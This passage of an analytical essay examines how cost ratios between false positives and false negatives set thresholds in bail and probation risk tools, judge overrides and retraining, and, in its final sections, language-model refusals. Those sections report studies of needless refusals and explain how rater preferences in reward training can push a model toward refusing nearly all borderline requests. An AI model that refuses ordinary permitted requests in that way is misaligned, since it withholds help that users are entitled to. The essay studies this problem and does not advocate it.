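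These ratios include the range of 0.44:1 to 0.66:1 that Kleinberg and colleagues' thresholds imply for New York's judges. In this range the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did, which suggests the judges already had roughly the values the simulation assumed. Replacing the judges with the algorithm barely improved the threshold and lost whatever they had noticed about defendants in the middle of the risk range. The harm was greatest in cases with white defendants. Full automation could also worsen the results of judges who had passed the test.

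Comparing worst cases is cautious, but it can hide a large difference. Suppose a judge jails ten people whom the algorithm would release, and the evidence shows only that between two and eight of them would miss court. The judge makes eight errors at worst, if only two would miss court, and the algorithm makes eight at worst, if eight would. At a 1:1 ratio the judge and the algorithm look equally good, but the two worst cases can't both be true, and either option could be better by six errors. So the 25% is a loss in full automation's worst-case performance. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with predictions instead, and found large gains from full automation.

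The finding about extreme cases is more useful to a court because it depends less on c. People with somewhat different values will still agree about a defendant with a 3% risk. But someone with a 10:1 ratio would release nearly all of the riskiest defendants, whom a judge with a 1:2 ratio would detain.

### Stating the ratio in Philadelphia

In 2005, Philadelphia's probation department asked the University of Pennsylvania for help preventing murders. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200 of them. It wanted to know who was likely to be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, so that a special unit could concentrate on those people.

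Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) asked the department's officials for a cost ratio before building the model in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*. When pressed for a number, the officials said that missing a future killer was about ten times as bad as flagging someone who wouldn't kill. This cost ratio of 1:10 is the reverse of Blackstone's and makes c equal to 1/11. The two ratios are easy to reconcile because the adverse action here was closer supervision and more services, not prison. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, the department was comparing a death with an unnecessary place in a more intensive unit.

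The forecast would have been of little use without a stated ratio, because only 322 of the 30,000 people in the training data faced such a charge. A model could be right about 99% of the time by flagging nobody. A standard logistic regression flagged two people, one of them correctly. The researchers' model, which used a stated ratio, flagged 1,901 people, including 137 of the 322, and missed the other 185.

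But the researchers applied the ratio by adjusting the model until it made roughly ten false positives for every false negative (1,764 to 185). This confuses error counts with error costs, as some readers of Blackstone do. If each needless flag costs 1 and each missed killer costs 10, the model's errors cost 1,764 + 1,850 = 3,614, even assuming that closer supervision prevents every killing by someone on the list. Flagging nobody would have cost 3,220. The list was too long for the stated ratio, because only 7.2% of the people on it faced a charge, and a ratio of 1:10 justifies flagging someone only if their risk is at least 9.1%.

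The tool did not necessarily do harm. Fewer than half of the city's murders appeared to lead to an arrest, so some of the false positives may have killed someone. If another 36 people on the list had tried to kill someone without being charged, flagging the whole list would have done as much good as harm. The officials also thought the extra attention might be a good idea regardless. They raised no objection to the results at any ratio from 1:7 to 1:12, so by "ten" they probably just meant "much worse".

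In 2009 the department began to use a broader forecast for all new cases. It put people in the high-risk group if they were likely to commit a serious crime, such as robbery or rape, within two years. The department's leaders again started with a ratio of 1:10. According to Barnes and Hyatt, the model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could manage, which was about 15% of its cases. The researchers rebuilt the model until the group was small enough. The version the department adopted in 2011 made 11,700 false positives and 4,468 false negatives in its training data. Barnes and Hyatt divide the first number by the second and call the result, 2.6, the cost ratio. This too is based on a count of errors, and the number of available officers seems to have influenced it more than anyone's view of how bad the errors were.

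Staffing can reasonably affect c, because when the high-risk unit is full, giving a place to someone harmless keeps out someone dangerous. A false positive therefore does more harm when places are scarce. But c then depends on the budget and would fall if the department hired more officers. Staffing also affected what counted as an error, because treating burglary as a serious crime, or looking five years ahead instead of two, would have made the high-risk group too large to handle.

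A balance of error counts also may not hold for cases from another period. The model identified an estimated 61% of serious offenders in its training data but only 35% in an older set of cases from 2001.

### Who may state it

Barnes says in an article from the Office of Justice Programs that balancing the errors is "not the job of the team's statisticians". He thinks an agency's leaders should do it because they have to live with the consequences. Having leaders decide is better than leaving the balance to a software default. But they live mainly with the consequences of false negatives, such as a murder by someone they were supervising, while people on probation live with the consequences of false positives.

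In *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023) see the same imbalance in the politics of bail, where the press rarely covers people who lose a job or a home because a court jailed them needlessly. They studied New Mexico, where a judge may detain a defendant only if the prosecutor proves danger by "clear and convincing evidence". Some politicians wanted courts to presume certain defendants dangerous, such as everyone charged with a violent felony, unless the defence showed otherwise.

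The researchers applied such rules to more than 15,000 felony defendants whom the courts had released. Missing outcomes are much less of a problem here than in most bail studies, because the question is which additional people the rules would jail, and the courts had released all of them. When a rule used only the current charge and the defendant's past record, at most 5% of the defendants it picked out faced a new charge for a violent felony. The figure was 7% among defendants who had both the highest score on a risk assessment tool and its warning flag for violence. The broadest rules would jail at least 20 people to prevent one such felony. They are worthwhile only if the felony is at least 19 times as bad as a needless detention, which makes c at most 0.05, but a politician can support such a rule without ever considering that number.

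The governor's spokesperson replied that the study's data included nearly 100 defendants charged with new violent felonies, and that this meant nearly 100 victims and their families. That is a good reason to count false negatives, but it doesn't determine how many needless detentions would be acceptable to prevent one.

Moore and colleagues write that the relative cost of the errors is "a matter for stakeholders to determine", but stakeholders disagree widely. The broadest proposals in New Mexico imply a c of 0.05 or less, while the median respondent in Stevenson and Mayson's survey would accept a month's detention only to prevent an almost certain assault, which puts c close to 1. Across a range that wide, hardly any policy is better than its rivals at every c, so the method of discarding inferior policies leaves nearly all the choices between them unresolved.

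A legislature probably has the best claim to settle the tradeoff, since voters can remove its members and sometimes overrule it directly. In 2018 California passed a law that presumed some defendants dangerous if they were "assessed as high risk", and voters repealed it by referendum in 2020. But legislatures write phrases like "high risk" and "clear and convincing", not probabilities. If nobody else turns the phrase into a number, the people who configure the tool will have to. A legislature could at least ask what ratio a bill implies before voting on it, which takes a few lines of arithmetic once someone has collected the outcomes.

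### Judges who can overrule the tool

A stated ratio determines what a tool recommends, but a judge who can overrule the tool applies their own threshold. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges rejected 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. They detained 17% of defendants, almost the same share as the tool recommended, but many of those detained were people the tool had recommended releasing.

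A judge might overrule the tool because of different values or a different view of who is risky. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) under each of the 62 judges with the rate the tool would have produced at that judge's release rate. The two misconduct rates would match if a judge differed from the tool only in values, but 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, and 69% of them would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

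Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that about 9% of the people they jailed would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among the people they released. The margin of error is wide enough that the rate for the jailed group could be 20%. The estimate relies on the same kind of extrapolation as the New York study of discrimination, but it is more reliable here because some judges released more than 95% of defendants.

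A focus on preventing the worst crimes does not seem to explain the judges' poor results. The findings hardly changed when the analysis was limited to violent offences, or when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its estimated cost to society. Racial fairness is a better defence for some judges. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the tool between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way. But the judges who did better on misconduct also tended to do better on fairness, so efforts to be fairer probably don't explain most of the poor results.

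The more skilled judges overruled the tool about as often as the others and had similar experience and politics, though former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group. The skilled judges more often set conditions such as addiction treatment and less often required money bail. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic facts such as race. The less skilled judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the skilled group included every judge with more than a 10% estimated chance of matching or beating the tool and so probably contained some who did worse.

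A ban on overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court could restrict only the weaker judges, since a judge's results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. However, the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to make this fair.

The recommendation can also change the judge's threshold. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, which fits the idea that the recommendation reduces the downside of leniency for the judge. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* formally models the same idea by assuming that people see a downside in departing from a recommendation.

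Suppose a judge puts the cost of a needless detention at 4 and of a missed court date at 6, including 2 for the blame the judge would get. The judge's c is 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. If the tool recommends release and this removes the blame, c becomes 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The judge will now release defendants with risks between 40% and 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about them. An observer inferring the judge's values would get a different answer depending on the tool's recommendation.

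### Overrides in the next training data

Developers have updated the mid-Atlantic city's tool several times to reflect more recent defendants. The outcomes available for these updates come from defendants whom judges released, so their overrides partly determine what the next version can learn.

Suppose a tool recommends detaining anyone whose risk of missing court is above 30%. It correctly estimates a 40% risk for a group of 100 defendants, so it recommends detaining them all. Skilled judges reject half of the recommendations. They release 50 people, of whom 10 miss court, and jail 50, of whom 30 would have done so. The new records include outcomes only for the people released, so they show a 20% risk for this type of defendant. A tool retrained on them would recommend releasing all 100, including the 50 whom the judges had good reason to jail. Overrides that improve decisions can therefore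 make the retrained tool worse, unless judges record why they overruled it.

Training on decisions instead of outcomes has a different problem, which is that an existing tool may have influenced the decisions. In the data from Angelova and colleagues, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The judges' decisions therefore partly reflect the threshold that the tool's designers chose. A copy trained on those decisions would partly reflect it too, as would an estimate of the judges' c. Hearings in which the judge doesn't see the recommendation, like some of those in Dane County, give a cleaner record of how judges decide on their own.

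### When a language model refuses

When someone asks a language model for help, refusing is the adverse action. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, and helping with a harmful one is a false negative. The right c varies greatly between requests. If helping one attacker make a biological weapon would be a million times as bad as refusing one honest student, c is about one in a million, and the model should refuse even if nearly everyone who asks is a student. For a question about picking locks, c might be above one half.

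Developers usually can't learn from outcomes here, because they rarely find out what a user did with an answer and can't observe what a refused user would have done with one. They rely instead on people or other models to judge the responses, much as platforms do in content moderation.

Those judgments are more reliable for needless refusals than for harmful help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two evaluators and found that their measurements had a correlation of 0.990 for needless refusals, but only 0.356 for harmful help in borderline responses. The evaluators disagreed mostly about responses that gave partial or indirect help, or that began with a warning. Unlike needless detentions, needless refusals are the easier error to count, because a tester can write plainly harmless requests and see which ones the model refuses. A developer who improves whatever is easiest to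 measure would tend to make the model more permissive.

Needless refusals can come from misreading requests, so a high rate of them doesn't show that a model has a low c, either. The same audit found that several models refused more often on a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program has misread the request, and changing how it weighs errors would be the wrong remedy.

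People can disagree even about whether a response is a refusal. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three people labelled 50 responses, and each pair agreed on 82% to 90% of them. A panel of automated classifiers differed from the human majority only in labelling five more responses as refusals, so a developer who used this panel would count too many refusals.

How bad a refusal is also depends on how the model refuses. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), which studies refusals informed by psychology, one human annotator gave very low scores to some short replies that consisted mainly of a safety statement and a list of resources, but the automated judge rated them highly. If developers trained a model to score well with that judge, training would do little to discourage brief refusals.

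These studies concern how people evaluate responses. To see how the raters' values could enter a model, it helps to work through a common method of training. Raters compare two responses to the same request, and developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. The difference d between the scores of a refusal and a helpful answer is set so that

share of raters who prefer the refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

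The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. If there are only two possible responses, the best solution multiplies the original odds of refusing by e^(d/β).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person making a request means harm. Of 100 raters, 70 have a c of 0.1 and prefer a refusal, while 30 have a c of 0.5 and prefer to help. Then d is log(70/30), or about 0.85, and with β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusing by about 4,800. A model that refused such requests 1% of the time before training would refuse 98% of the time afterward. If the developers had hired 45 strict raters and 55 lenient ones, the same model would refuse about 0.1% of the time. Real training involves many possible responses and is less exact, but the example shows how training can turn a modest majority among raters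 into a nearly fixed policy. The result is close to the median threshold that an aid learns by copying three judges, and in both cases nobody has to choose it.

The main alternative is to state the tradeoff in written principles. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Outsiders can read and criticise these documents, and the companies can change them without collecting every label again. But a principle such as "refuse if serious harm is likely" doesn't specify a threshold. One reader may take "likely" to mean 20% and another 60%, and a model that applies the principle to its own responses could also read it either way.

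Developers could make a principle more precise by stating how many of 1,000 people sending the same message would have to mean harm before the model should refuse. They could then test whether the model follows that threshold, as Yamin and colleagues did with medical referrals. Raters could still help estimate how many of the 1,000 actually mean harm, which is a question of fact.

The company still chooses the number. It has a financial reason to avoid both errors, since needless refusals drive away customers and harmful help brings lawsuits and bad publicity. Its incentive to avoid harmful help is weakest where the harm is hard to trace to the model, because the victims are often neither customers nor raters and may never learn that a model was involved.
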